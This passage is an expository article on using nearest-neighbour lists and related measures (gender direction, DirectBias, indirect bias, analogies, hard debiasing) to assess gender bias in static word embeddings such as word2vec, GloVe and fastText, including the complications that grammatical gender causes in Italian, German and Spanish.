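# Nearest-neighbour lists as a test for gender bias in static word embeddings

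## Word vectors, similarity and the gender direction

A static word embedding is a table that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. The vector is a list of numbers, usually between 50 and 1,000, computed from the words that appear near that word in a large collection of text, the corpus. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Since at least 2013, researchers have listed a word's nearest neighbours, the words whose vectors are closest to its own, to get a quick impression of what an embedding captures.

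Embeddings pick up some stereotypes. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that a widely used embedding of Google News text produces the analogy in their title. Neighbour lists are another way to look for stereotypes. If the closest words to "nurse" mostly lean female, the embedding seems to have absorbed a stereotype about nurses. Researchers disagree about how much such a list proves. They also disagree about debiasing, which means changing an embedding or its training so that it scores lower on some measure of bias, because the score may fall while the stereotype stays. Most of the experiments date from 2016 to 2023, and language models have since replaced static embeddings for much of their former work.

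### One vector per word

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In the 1950s linguists noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" tend to appear near the same words, such as "eye" or "examined". Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "ongchoi", a word most readers will not know. Somebody who reads that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic, is superb over rice, and has leaves that go with salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar sentences.

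The program that made the idea cheap to apply was word2vec, from a team at Google. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, set out the version that most people mean by the name, skip-gram with negative sampling. It keeps two vectors for every word, a target vector and a context vector, and typically starts them at random. It then moves through the corpus and looks a few words to either side of each position. On reaching "tablespoon of apricot jam", it pairs the target "apricot" with the real context word "jam", and also with a few noise words that it draws at random, say "Tolstoy" and "matrix". The training task is to tell the real pair from the fake ones. For a target vector w and a context vector c, the estimated probability that the pair is real is

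σ(c · w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c · w)),

where c · w is the dot product: multiply the two vectors position by position and add up the results. Training minimises

L = −[log σ(c_real · w) + Σ log σ(−c_noise · w)],

with the sum running over the noise words. Each step nudges the target vector of "apricot" towards the context vector of "jam" and away from the context vectors of "Tolstoy" and "matrix". Mikolov and colleagues found that two to five noise words per real one are enough for a large corpus. They also skipped many occurrences of words like "the", since nearly every word occurs near "the" and little follows from it. At the end one usually keeps the target vectors and throws the context vectors away, though some people add the two together.

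Because the model has separate tables of target and context vectors, two words can end up close without ever occurring together. Even if "oculist" and "eye-doctor" never share a sentence, training pulls both of their target vectors towards the context vectors of "eye" and "examined", and so towards each other. Linguists call this second-order co-occurrence, meaning that the two words have similar neighbours in text. First-order co-occurrence is the relation between words that appear side by side, such as "wrote" and "book".

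The difference matters a good deal for gender. Writers tend to leave out what readers already expect, and Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". Counting adjacent pairs would therefore make nursing look like a male occupation. The vector for "nurse" is nevertheless closer to female words than to male ones, and the researchers attribute this to the second-order nature of the training.

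It is not fully clear why this procedure gives such good vectors. In *word2vec Explained* (2014), Yoav Goldberg and Omer Levy gave the explanation above, that training moves the vectors of words with many contexts in common closer together, but called it "very hand-wavy".

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, began with the counts instead. Their program first tallies how often each word occurs near each other word in the whole corpus, and then fits vectors to the table of counts. If X is the number of times word j appears near word i, training aims for

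w_i · c_j + b_i + b_j ≈ log X,

where the two b terms are single numbers that absorb how common each word is. Rare pairs get little weight in the fit because their counts are noisy, and the weight stops rising once a pair has occurred 100 times. The motivation was that ratios of probabilities carry more meaning than the probabilities themselves. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, it was close to one. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" comes to encode that contrast. The same reasoning is what makes it sensible to subtract "she" from "he".

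A third program, fastText, also takes spelling into account. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) gave a vector to every run of three to six letters and to each whole word, then represented a word as the sum of its own vector and those of its pieces. Markers for the start and end of a word keep the pronoun "her" distinct from the letters h-e-r inside "where". The method can build a vector for a word that never appeared in the corpus, and German "Tischtennis" (table tennis) and "Tennis" share pieces from the start. Words in a fastText neighbour list may therefore be close partly because they are spelled alike.

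Static embeddings remain in use, mostly where speed or ease of inspection matters more than accuracy. A language model such as BERT computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so "nurse" gets different vectors in "the nurse left" and "to nurse a drink", while a static embedding has one vector for both. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) cites a 2019 finding that static embeddings explain less than 5% of the variance in BERT's vectors. But context does not always override a stereotype. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, found that a Dutch BERT often kept a stereotypically male occupation on the male side even in sentences like "She is a plumber". Social scientists like static embeddings because they can train one on texts from a given period or country and treat it as a record of usage there. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar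 Transition* (2025) tracks year by year how strongly words for home, work and politics are associated with women or men, and *Increasingly separate spheres?* combines word2vec and fastText to follow Chinese state discourse on gender from 1990 to 2023. Engineers use static embeddings for speed. *SwiftEmbed* (2025) replaces the neural network with a table lookup for real-time applications, and *StaRSE* (2026) does something similar for Russian sentences on ordinary processors. Word2vec is also common in résumé parsing and job recommendation, according to *Schizophrenia more employable than depression?*, and there a gender stereotype in the vectors could do direct harm. Researchers also still train new static embeddings. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe on newer text, partly because the 2014 vectors had no entry for "covid".

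### Cosine similarity and the neighbour list

To say which words are close one needs a measure of closeness, and the usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths matters. The plain dot product favours long vectors, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors than rare ones, so without the division common words would crowd into everybody's list.

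A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Each word vector has three dimensions, which stand loosely for medicine, femaleness and being a person. Vectors in real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, none with a clear meaning of its own.

| Word | Vector | Length | Dot product with "nurse" | Cosine with "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 49 | 1.00 |
| doctor | (6, −2, 3) | 7 | 41 | 0.84 |
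| hospital | (12, 0, −5) | 13 | 57 | 0.63 |
| woman | (0, 12, 9) | 15 | 51 | 0.49 |

The dot product of "nurse" and "doctor" is 6 × 6 + 2 × (−2) + 3 × 3 = 41, and dividing by the product of their lengths, 7 × 7, gives a cosine similarity of 0.84. The similarity is 57 / (7 × 13) = 0.63 for "hospital" and 51 / (7 × 15) = 0.49 for "woman". The neighbours of "nurse" are therefore "doctor", "hospital" and "woman", in that order. Ranking by raw dot product would put "hospital" first and "doctor" last, only because the vectors for "hospital" and "woman" are longer.

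To make a neighbour list for a target word, one computes its cosine similarity to every other word in the vocabulary and keeps the k words with the highest values, in descending order. Jurafsky and Martin report that in one GloVe embedding, the seven nearest words to "frog" are "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana", "lizard" and "eleutherodactylus". Four of these are scientific names for frogs or groups of frogs, probably because of the text the embedding was trained on.

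A nearest-neighbour list always has k entries, however far away the last one is. A word in a crowded part of the space may have ten neighbours with cosines above 0.7, while an isolated word may have none above 0.4. The two lists look alike unless the cosines are printed with them.

Words can also be close for different reasons. "Nurse" is related to "doctor" by similar meaning and to "hospital" because nurses work there, and the cosine does not distinguish the two relations. Which relation dominates depends partly on how many words on each side of a given word the training program looked at. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment on "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. With two words on each side, the nearest neighbours were other fictional schools, such as "Sunnydale". With five, they were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and other words from the same books. So somebody who checks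 "nurse" for stereotyped neighbours may find other occupations in one embedding and words about hospitals in another, for reasons unrelated to gender.

### Gender-specific words and the gender direction

In the invented example, "woman" is a neighbour of "nurse", which does not by itself show bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues made this point about the real vectors: "nurse" is close to "woman" and also somewhat close to "man", since all three are words for people. A difference between the two distances suggests bias, except for a word like "brother", which ought to be closer to "man".

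They therefore split the vocabulary into gender-specific words, whose definitions include gender, such as "mother" or "king", and gender-neutral words, which are all the rest. Stereotypes don't affect the classification, so "nurse" and "captain" are both neutral. They first cut the Google News vocabulary down to 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases, searched dictionary definitions for terms like "female" or "son", and pruned the results by hand to 218 gender-specific words. They then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 entries in the full vocabulary of three million. They acknowledged that some of these decisions required judgement. "Rabbi" and "beard" are hard to classify, and "nursing" is neutral as a profession but gender-specific when it means breastfeeding.

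A base pair is a pair of gender-specific words used to define gender in the vector space. The simplest method uses one pair, "she" and "he", and subtracts the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" to get a gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the other way round, which only swaps the signs. In GloVe, by the fitting rule above, the dot product of the gender direction with a word's context vector is roughly the logarithm of how many times more likely that word is to appear near "he" than near "she".

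One pair is a fragile basis, however. "Man" is also an exclamation, a verb and an old word for humanity, and "grandfather" can mean to exempt from a new rule, which "grandmother" cannot. Each pair has associations of its own, and finite text adds noise. For these reasons the differences within pairs are not parallel, as they would be if gender were a single clean ingredient. The 2016 paper used ten base pairs:

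- she and he, her and his, herself and himself
- woman and man, girl and boy, gal and guy, female and male
- daughter and son, mother and father
- Mary and John

To check each gendered word pair, the researchers asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition and tested whether each word lay closer to the correct half of the pair. They classified 92% of the words correctly using "she" and "he", but only 75% using "Mary" and "John".

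The gender direction, g, is defined as the first principal component of the ten difference vectors, which is the direction along which they vary most. This component accounts for most of their variance, far more than the top component of ten random vectors does.

A word's projection bias is cos(w, g), the component along g of its vector scaled to length one. Suppose the invented example also includes "man", with the vector (0, −12, 9). "Man" minus "woman" is then (0, −24, 0), which scales to g = (0, −1, 0), so positive values mean male. "Nurse" has a projection bias of −2/7, or −0.29, "doctor" has +0.29 and "hospital" has 0. For a single base pair, with both words scaled to length one, the projection carries the same information as a comparison of the two similarities. "Nurse" has a cosine of 0.03 with "man" and 0.49 with "woman", and the gap of −0.46, divided by the length of the difference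 vector (1.6), is again −0.29. In this example, "nurse" leans female but its nearest neighbour leans male.

In the Google News vectors, the occupations furthest towards "she" included "homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian", and those furthest towards "he" included "maestro", "skipper", "philosopher" and "captain". Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the projection in a GloVe embedding of web text and got much the same ordering, with a rank correlation of 0.81, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to word2vec or to news writing.

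To reduce all this to one number for a whole embedding, they averaged over a set N of gender-neutral words:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c.

Here |N| is the number of words in the set, and the exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the formula gives the average size of the projection bias. With c = 0, any lean counts as 1, however slight, which might suit a setting like college admissions where even a small preference is unacceptable. For "nurse", "doctor" and "hospital" in the invented example, DirectBias is 0.19 with c = 1 and 0.67 with c = 0. Without the absolute value, the female lean of "nurse" and the male lean of "doctor" would cancel.

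For 327 occupation words in the Google News vectors, DirectBias with c = 1 was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial component along the gender direction. But 0.08 is only somewhat higher than the average absolute cosine between two random directions in 300 dimensions, which is about 0.05. This comparison is rough because word vectors are not spread out evenly like random ones. The occupations with the most extreme values are stronger evidence because they are recognisable stereotypes, but an average over 327 words mostly hides them.

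DirectBias is a global measure that scores a chosen set of words, and it is still in use. *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings* (Mourad, Abu Salem and Elbassuoni, 2025) adapted it to news archives and Wikipedia, along with WEAT, a test that compares average similarities between sets of words. Hard debiasing, the 2016 method for removing the gender direction from gender-neutral words, drives scores of this kind to zero by construction. DirectBias measures each word only against g, so it leaves out indirect bias, which is the similarity between two gender-neutral words that is due to gender associations they share. A neighbour list, by contrast, is based only on similarities between words.

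## What a gendered neighbour does and does not show

Gendered words do rank high in real neighbour lists. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, give these examples from a GloVe embedding of the January 2017 Wikipedia, with each neighbour's rank in brackets:

| Target word | Some of its neighbours |
|---|---|
| nurse | mother (12), woman (24), filipina (31) |
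| receptionist | housekeeper (9), hairdresser (15), prostitute (69) |
| schoolteacher | homemaker (2), housewife (4), waitress (8) |
| prostitute | housekeeper (19), hairdresser (41), babysitter (44) |

The embedding has 322,636 words, so even a word's 69th-nearest neighbour is very close to it. Kumar and colleagues call such cases "illicit proximities", meaning that the two words are close largely because both lean towards the same gender. But a rank alone does not show why two words are close. The examples are also selective. Eleven words are closer to "nurse" than "mother" is, and they may well be words like "doctor" and "hospital".

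### Where gendered neighbours come from

Sometimes a word's definition is enough to explain its neighbours, as with "brother" and "man". Less obviously, "nurse" has a single vector for both the job and the verb meaning to breastfeed, which may account for some of its closeness to "mother".

Words can also be neighbours because they appear in texts on the same topic. Articles about childbirth mention both nurses and mothers, whatever their writers believe about nurses. "Schoolteacher" and "homemaker" probably appear as neighbours partly because Wikipedia biographies begin with a line on what the subject's parents did. Both words fit after "his mother was a", as does "waitress".

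A gendered neighbour may also appear because of who holds the job in the texts. If most nurses in a corpus are women, "nurse" will often appear near "she" and "her", and its vector will reflect that. "Filipina" may be on the list because so many nurses come from the Philippines. Embeddings do reflect such facts about society. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) reports that the gender associations of themed word sets in tweets correlate with countries' gender-gap statistics, while random word sets explain at most 9% of the variation.

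A gendered neighbour can also reflect a stereotype, where writers associate a job with women more strongly than the facts warrant. Stereotypes and actual staffing affect the vector through the same contexts, so a neighbour list cannot separate them. Bolukbasi and colleagues conceded that most associations mix gender with other factors and are hard to disentangle. How much this matters depends on the use. A historian studying how people wrote about nurses may be happy with the mixture. In software that ranks job applicants, however, an accurate record of who used to hold the job can do as much damage as a false belief about who should hold it.

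### Grammatical gender

In many languages, grammatical agreement is a further reason for gendered neighbours, and it has little to do with society. Italian articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun's gender, so a long "viaggio" (journey, masculine) is "lungo" and a long "gita" (trip, feminine) is "lunga". Word2vec treats "lungo" and "lunga" as two different context words, so nouns of the same gender share more contexts and end up closer together.

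Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, trained word2vec on the January 2018 Wikipedia in three languages. Most of the ten nearest neighbours of "gita" were feminine, and "viaggio" was not among them. In English, "journey" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "trip". To measure the effect, they took 529 pairs of nouns for inanimate things and compared the pairs that share a gender in Italian or German with those that do not. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the English translations of the same pairs served as a control. These are the average cosine similarities:

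| Language | Pairs that share a gender | Pairs that do not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English, for the Italian pairs | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English, for the German pairs | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

The control is necessary. More than half of the German gap also appears in English, so that part comes from the choice of pairs rather than from grammar. In Italian, grammar accounts for nearly all of the gap.

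Even a gap of 0.057 makes a large difference to ranks in a neighbour list. Among the Italian pairs that people had rated most similar, one noun's average rank in the other's list was 4,884 if they shared a gender and 12,947 if they did not. In English the order was reversed, with averages of 6,978 for the same-gender pairs and 2,467 for the different-gender pairs.

Grammatical gender also resembles social bias under the usual measure. Gonen and colleagues subtracted each word's similarity to "she" from its similarity to "he". In English, "manager" scored 0.06 and "nurse" −0.10. With the Italian pronouns, the masculine noun "secolo" (century) scored 0.073 and the feminine noun "zuppa" (soup) −0.079, so by this measure "secolo" is more male than "manager". Whether grammar affects how speakers think of objects is a separate dispute. An experiment from 2003 suggested that German speakers, for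 whom "key" is masculine, describe keys in more masculine terms than Spanish speakers, for whom it is feminine. Attempts to replicate this failed, and Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, found evidence against the idea with a computational version of the experiment in nine languages.

The effect of grammatical gender can outweigh the stereotypes that researchers are looking for. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained word2vec on film and television subtitles and applied WEAT, a test that compares average similarities between word sets. The association of male words with masculine nouns and female words with feminine nouns had an effect size of 1.9 in both German and Spanish. The association of men with careers and women with family had an effect size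 of 0.85 in German and 1.0 in Spanish, and neither was statistically significant. This career and family association vanished among masculine nouns alone. When they replaced every word in the corpus with its dictionary form, which removes gender agreement, the grammatical effect nearly disappeared.

Dictionary forms also lose tense and number, so Gonen and colleagues changed only the context words and left the target words intact. For Italian, they switched all gendered context words to the feminine, which cut the gap from 0.057 to 0.013. The list for "vaso" (jar, masculine) then lost the masculine words for tray and cover and gained four feminine words for bowls, basins and pitchers, which are better neighbours for a jar. A cruder version removed only about a third of the excess over English, partly because the software that looked up word forms failed to link the masculine and feminine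 forms of some common Italian articles.

For words that refer to people, grammar and society are harder to pull apart. Spanish has "enfermera" for a female nurse and "enfermero" for a male one. Each is close to other words of its own gender, and that is no stereotype. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, therefore computed two directions for a Spanish fastText embedding. They derived a grammatical direction, m, from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, and a gender direction, g, from pairs such as "mujer" and "hombre" (woman and man). The two overlapped, with a cosine of 0.389, so they subtracted the shared part:

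g_s = g − (g · m) m.

Along g_s, most nouns for objects, such as "map" and "spoon", lay near zero, but feminine job titles lay further to the female side than masculine ones lay to the male side. Zhou and colleagues also placed English and Spanish words in one shared space, where "lawyer" was closer to "abogado" (male lawyer) than to "abogada" (female lawyer), and "nurse" was closer to "enfermera" than to "enfermero". This is better evidence of a stereotype than an ordinary neighbour list, because the two Spanish words in each pair name the same job and differ only in gender.

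In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) extended the separation to language models such as BERT. They put nearly 6,000 nouns each from Spanish and French into neutral template sentences and got a cleaner grammatical gender direction from these than from Wikipedia sentences. Nouns for objects can also carry some social gender. Spanish literature often links "luna" (the moon, feminine) with emotion and softness, so some of the word's female lean may come from what people write about the moon.

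### A comparison word and a baseline

In English, "woman" is the 24th nearest neighbour of "nurse". By the argument of Bolukbasi and colleagues, this suggests bias only if "man" is further away. Checking this requires the rank of "man" or, better, its cosine similarity to "nurse", but a list of selected neighbours gives neither. The difference would need little explanation if "man" ranked 26th, but a lot if it ranked 2,000th.

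The first possibility is plausible. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) found in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* that "man" and "woman" are each other's nearest neighbours in the Google News vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words. A word close to one of them will usually be fairly close to the other.

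Some figures from *Gender Inequality in English Textbooks Around the World* (2025) show how misleading a single similarity can be. They give the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from each keyword to a cluster of female words and a cluster of male words:

| Keyword | Distance to female cluster | Distance to male cluster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretty | 0.76 | 0.81 | −0.05 |
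| nurse | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| doctor | 0.82 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| food | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| death | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

"Doctor" is closer to the female words than "nurse" is, but it is almost as close to the male words. The difference between each job's female and male similarities puts the two in the expected order, with "nurse" more feminine than "doctor". The female column alone would make medicine look more feminine than nursing in these textbooks.

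These differences also need a baseline. "Doctor" leans female by 0.01, but so does "food", so the lean of "doctor" means little. "Nurse" leans female by 0.03, which is more than "food" but still small. Zhang and colleagues computed such differences in the Google News vectors for 48,088 common words and ten base pairs. The average was almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.053, so a difference of 0.03 would be ordinary there. The textbook vectors may be less spread out, so they would need their own baseline.

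Another problem with ranks is that they depend on how crowded the space around the target word is. In the Wikipedia embedding of Kumar and colleagues, "nurse" is among the 100 nearest neighbours of "sweetheart", but "sweetheart" is not among the 100 nearest to "nurse". This happens because the cosine between the two words is the same in both directions, while "nurse" has more neighbours above that value.

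A single list of nearest neighbours has no comparison word, such as "woman" for "man" or "nurse" for "surgeon", and no baseline for how gendered an ordinary word's neighbours are. Neighbour share, the proportion of a word's nearest neighbours that lean male or female, at least gives a number to compare across words.

### Indirect bias

Neither "hairdresser" nor "receptionist" has gender in its definition, so comparing "woman" with "man" does not help explain why "hairdresser" is on the list for "receptionist". If the two are close because both lean female, that is indirect bias. But two words can lean the same way and be close for other reasons. For example, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would belong together even if neither did, because both relate to mathematics.

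Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a formula to estimate how much of a similarity is due to gender. Take word vectors of length one and split each into a part along the gender direction g and a remainder:

w_g = (w · g) g,  w_⊥ = w − w_g.

Then compute the cosine similarity of the two remainders and see how far it falls short of the original:

β(w, v) = [w · v − (w_⊥ · v_⊥) / (|w_⊥| |v_⊥|)] / (w · v).

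For two words with a positive similarity, β is the fraction of that similarity lost by removing the gender direction. It is zero if neither word has a gender component, and negative if removing the gender direction makes the words more similar, for example when one leans male and the other female.

They tried it on "softball" and "football". Neither word is gendered by definition, but in the United States softball is more of a women's sport. They ranked occupation words by how much closer each was to one sport than to the other, and computed β between the occupation and the sport it was closer to. The five most extreme words at the softball end were:

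| Occupation | β with "softball" |
|---|---|
| pitcher | −1% |
| bookkeeper | 20% |
| receptionist | 67% |
| registered nurse | 29% |
| waitress | 35% |

At the football end, "footballer" had a β of 2%, "businessman" 31% and "maestro" 42%. The results look sensible. Pitchers play softball and footballers play football, and gender contributes almost nothing to either similarity. Receptionists have no such connection with softball, and removing the gender direction removes two thirds of the similarity. "Waitress" and "businessman" are gender-specific words, so strictly they are not examples of indirect bias. After hard debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" in the top five at the softball end, while "bookkeeper" remained, at fourth. Bookkeeping has no obvious link with softball, so perhaps some of the association with women lies outside g.

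The percentages are hard to interpret because β depends heavily on how similar the words already were. If two words have a cosine similarity of 0.10 and gender components of 0.26 each, on the same side, their remainders have a cosine of (0.10 − 0.0676) / (1 − 0.0676), or 0.035, so β is 65%, about the same as for "receptionist" and "softball". Yet a cosine of 0.10 is below the average for random pairs in the Google News vectors, and such words would rarely be on each other's neighbour lists. Two words with a cosine of 0.60 could well be neighbours. If their gender components are 0.30 each, their remainders have a cosine of (0.60 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or 0.56, and β is only 7%.

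For two words with the same gender component a and a cosine similarity of s, the formula simplifies to

β = [a² / (1 − a²)] × [(1 − s) / s].

The second factor is 9 for a cosine of 0.10 and 0.67 for a cosine of 0.60, so close neighbours get a low β almost automatically. For β to reach 65% at a cosine of 0.60, both words would need gender components of about 0.70, whereas "nanny" has a component of 0.31 in the word2vec embedding that *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) examines. In absolute terms, the two invented pairs are not so different, since removing the gender direction lowers the distant pair's similarity by 0.065 and the close pair's by 0.04.

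This explains why Kumar and colleagues, who use β to flag stereotyped neighbours, set the threshold at 3%, 5% or 7%. These values are about right for actual neighbours, though they seem far too strict next to the 67% for "receptionist".

A low β does not prove that gender is irrelevant, because the formula covers only the part of gender that lies along g. The Italian nouns are a good test because the English control gives an independent estimate of what gender contributes. When Gonen and colleagues removed the gender direction from those nouns, the gap between same-gender and different-gender pairs shrank only from 0.057 to 0.049, a drop of one sixth of its excess over English. The other five sixths also came from gender, but lay in other directions. Similarly, a count based on β classed 65% of the neighbours of "nanny" as biased. After a treatment that encodes gender explicitly, the count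 fell to zero, but "nanny" was now surrounded by stereotypically female names.

### Analogies as neighbour searches

Word analogies such as the one in the title of the 2016 paper look like a different kind of evidence, but they come from a nearest-neighbour search as well. To complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ...", the standard method takes vectors of length one, computes the point

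p = computer programmer − man + woman,

and returns the word with the highest cosine similarity to p. The answer, "homemaker", is the top entry in the neighbour list of a computed point.

Strictly speaking, it is the top entry after a deletion. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual programs bar the three input words as answers. "Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" is arguably the only unbiased answer, and the programs cannot return it. Nissim and colleagues lifted the bar and ran some well-known examples again on the Google News vectors:

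| Query | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to ... | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to ... | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to ... | homemaker | computer programmer |

This undermines the popular examples, but the right-hand column doesn't show that the embedding is fair. A word's lean is its similarity to "woman" minus its similarity to "man". "Homemaker" can outrank the input word, "computer programmer", only if its lean is greater by more than one minus the cosine between the two words. That cosine is 0.50, so the leans would have to differ by more than 0.50, which is over nine times the standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues measured for such differences. The input word therefore ranks first almost regardless of any stereotype. When Nissim and colleagues allowed input words as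 answers on a standard set of analogies with known answers, accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.21, mostly because an input word displaced the correct answer, as in "man is to king as woman is to king".

Zhang and colleagues object to the analogies on other grounds. Because "man" and "woman" are so similar, subtracting one and adding the other doesn't move the point far, and the search returns words close to "computer programmer". "Homemaker" is one of these, with a cosine similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.13 for random pairs. They suspect that this similarity is noise, since neither term is common. By the same method, man is to "apple" as woman is to "apples". They also tested 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, such as countries and their capitals, using the first word of each pair as x in "man is to x as woman is to ...". The method returned the second word 22% of the time overall and 76% of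 the time for plurals.

So a sensible-looking answer does not prove that gender links the two words, though gender may still have played a part in "homemaker". If the step from "man" to "woman" had made no difference, the answer would have been the nearest neighbour of "computer programmer", and a cosine of 0.50 is rather low for that, given that the 550 pairs averaged 0.62. The step probably moved "homemaker" above several closer words. One could check by swapping "man" and "woman" in the query and seeing whether "homemaker" drops down the list. People rarely do this, and Nissim and colleagues note that nearly all published queries start from "man".

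Bolukbasi and colleagues had anticipated some of this. An appendix to the 2016 paper explains that the word closest to the computed point is often the input word itself, which is why the standard definition excludes it. It adds that the standard method tends to produce pairs with little connection to gender, such as "petite" and "diminutive" or "seventh inning" and "eighth inning". For their main experiment they therefore used a different procedure. They started from "she" and "he" alone, considered all pairs of words x and y no more than a distance of 1 apart, and ranked them by

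cos(she − he, x − y).

Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of the workers rated 72 pairs, such as "queen" and "king", as appropriate to gender, and 29, such as "sewing" and "carpentry", as stereotyped.

Zhang and colleagues extend their objection to this procedure. Because a distance of 1 means a cosine of 0.50, they conclude that it only returns similar words. This conclusion is too strong, because the limit on distance only decides which pairs are eligible. The procedure then ranks those pairs by how nearly parallel their difference is to the difference between "she" and "he". But as Nissim and colleagues note, the analogy in the paper's title came from the standard method that the appendix criticises, not from this procedure.

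The newer procedure is also sensitive to its settings. Nissim and colleagues applied its formula to "man is to doctor as woman is to ...". With the original distance limit, the answer was "nurse" when they used the 10,000 most frequent words, "midwife" with 50,000, and "gynecologist" with 100,000. "Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent word, so the 50,000-word cutoff had narrowly excluded it. Changing the limit to 0.8 with 50,000 words gave "doctors".

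Both critical papers accept that embeddings contain gender bias but object to the evidence offered for it. Nissim and colleagues give the example of a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias. In the first version, Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran their queries the wrong way round, but still found biased answers because they read down the list of results until they came to some. Nissim and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the nth answer should print all of the first n answers.

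## How debiasing changes a word's neighbours

If "nurse" is close to both "woman" and "housekeeper" partly because all three lean female, removing gender from the vectors should push both words down the neighbour list for "nurse". In published experiments, "woman" usually falls a long way while "housekeeper" often stays close, mostly because of the geometry of the vectors.

### Hard debiasing step by step

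Hard debiasing changes a trained embedding without retraining it. Bolukbasi and colleagues scale every vector to length one and find the gender direction g from the ten base pairs. They then neutralise the gender-neutral words and equalise pairs of gender-specific words.

Neutralising takes away a word's component along g and stretches what remains back to length one:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|.

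This step applies to every word outside the list of gender-specific words, including "nurse" and "table". "Queen" and "woman" are on the list because gender is part of their meaning.

"Nurse" now has a projection bias of zero, but it may still be closer to "woman" than to "man", because those two words differ in more than g. The 2016 paper gives the example of "babysit", which is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", by a wider margin than for other gender pairs. Equalising closes such gaps by rebuilding each pair. Let μ be the midpoint of the two vectors, and let ν be that midpoint without its component along g. The new vectors are

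ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g  and  ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g,

with the plus sign for whichever word originally lay further along g. The two words now differ only in gender, by the same amount in opposite directions, so any neutralised word is equally close to both.

The method measures gender from the pair's midpoint because both words in a pair sometimes lean the same way. In the Google News vectors, "male" leans female, though less than "female" does. Bolukbasi and colleagues guess that phrases like "male nurse" are the cause. If the method kept each word on its original side of zero, "male" and "female" would end up with the same vector.

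In the invented example from the first section, "nurse", (6, 2, 3), and "doctor", (6, −2, 3), both become (6, 0, 3) before rescaling, so their cosine rises from 0.84 to 1. The cosine of "nurse" with "woman" falls from 0.49 to 0.27, and with "man" it rises from 0.03 to 0.27. Equalising changes nothing here, because "man" and "woman" already differ only in gender.

The equalising step removes some real differences between paired words, such as the separate meaning of "grandfather" as a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried a softer version, which shrinks the gender components of neutral words while keeping all dot products near their original values, but it removed fewer stereotypes. Hard debiasing cut the share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 analogies from 19% to 6%, and scores on two standard tests of word similarity changed by less than half a point.

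### The effect on similarity

Take two word vectors w and v of length one, with cosine similarity c and gender components a and b. Split each, as for β, into a part along g and a remainder:

w = a g + w_⊥,  v = b g + v_⊥.

Multiplying out gives c = ab + w_⊥ · v_⊥, so the dot product of the remainders is c − ab. By Pythagoras, their lengths are √(1 − a²) and √(1 − b²). If both words are gender-neutral, hard debiasing neutralises both, and their new cosine similarity is

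(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

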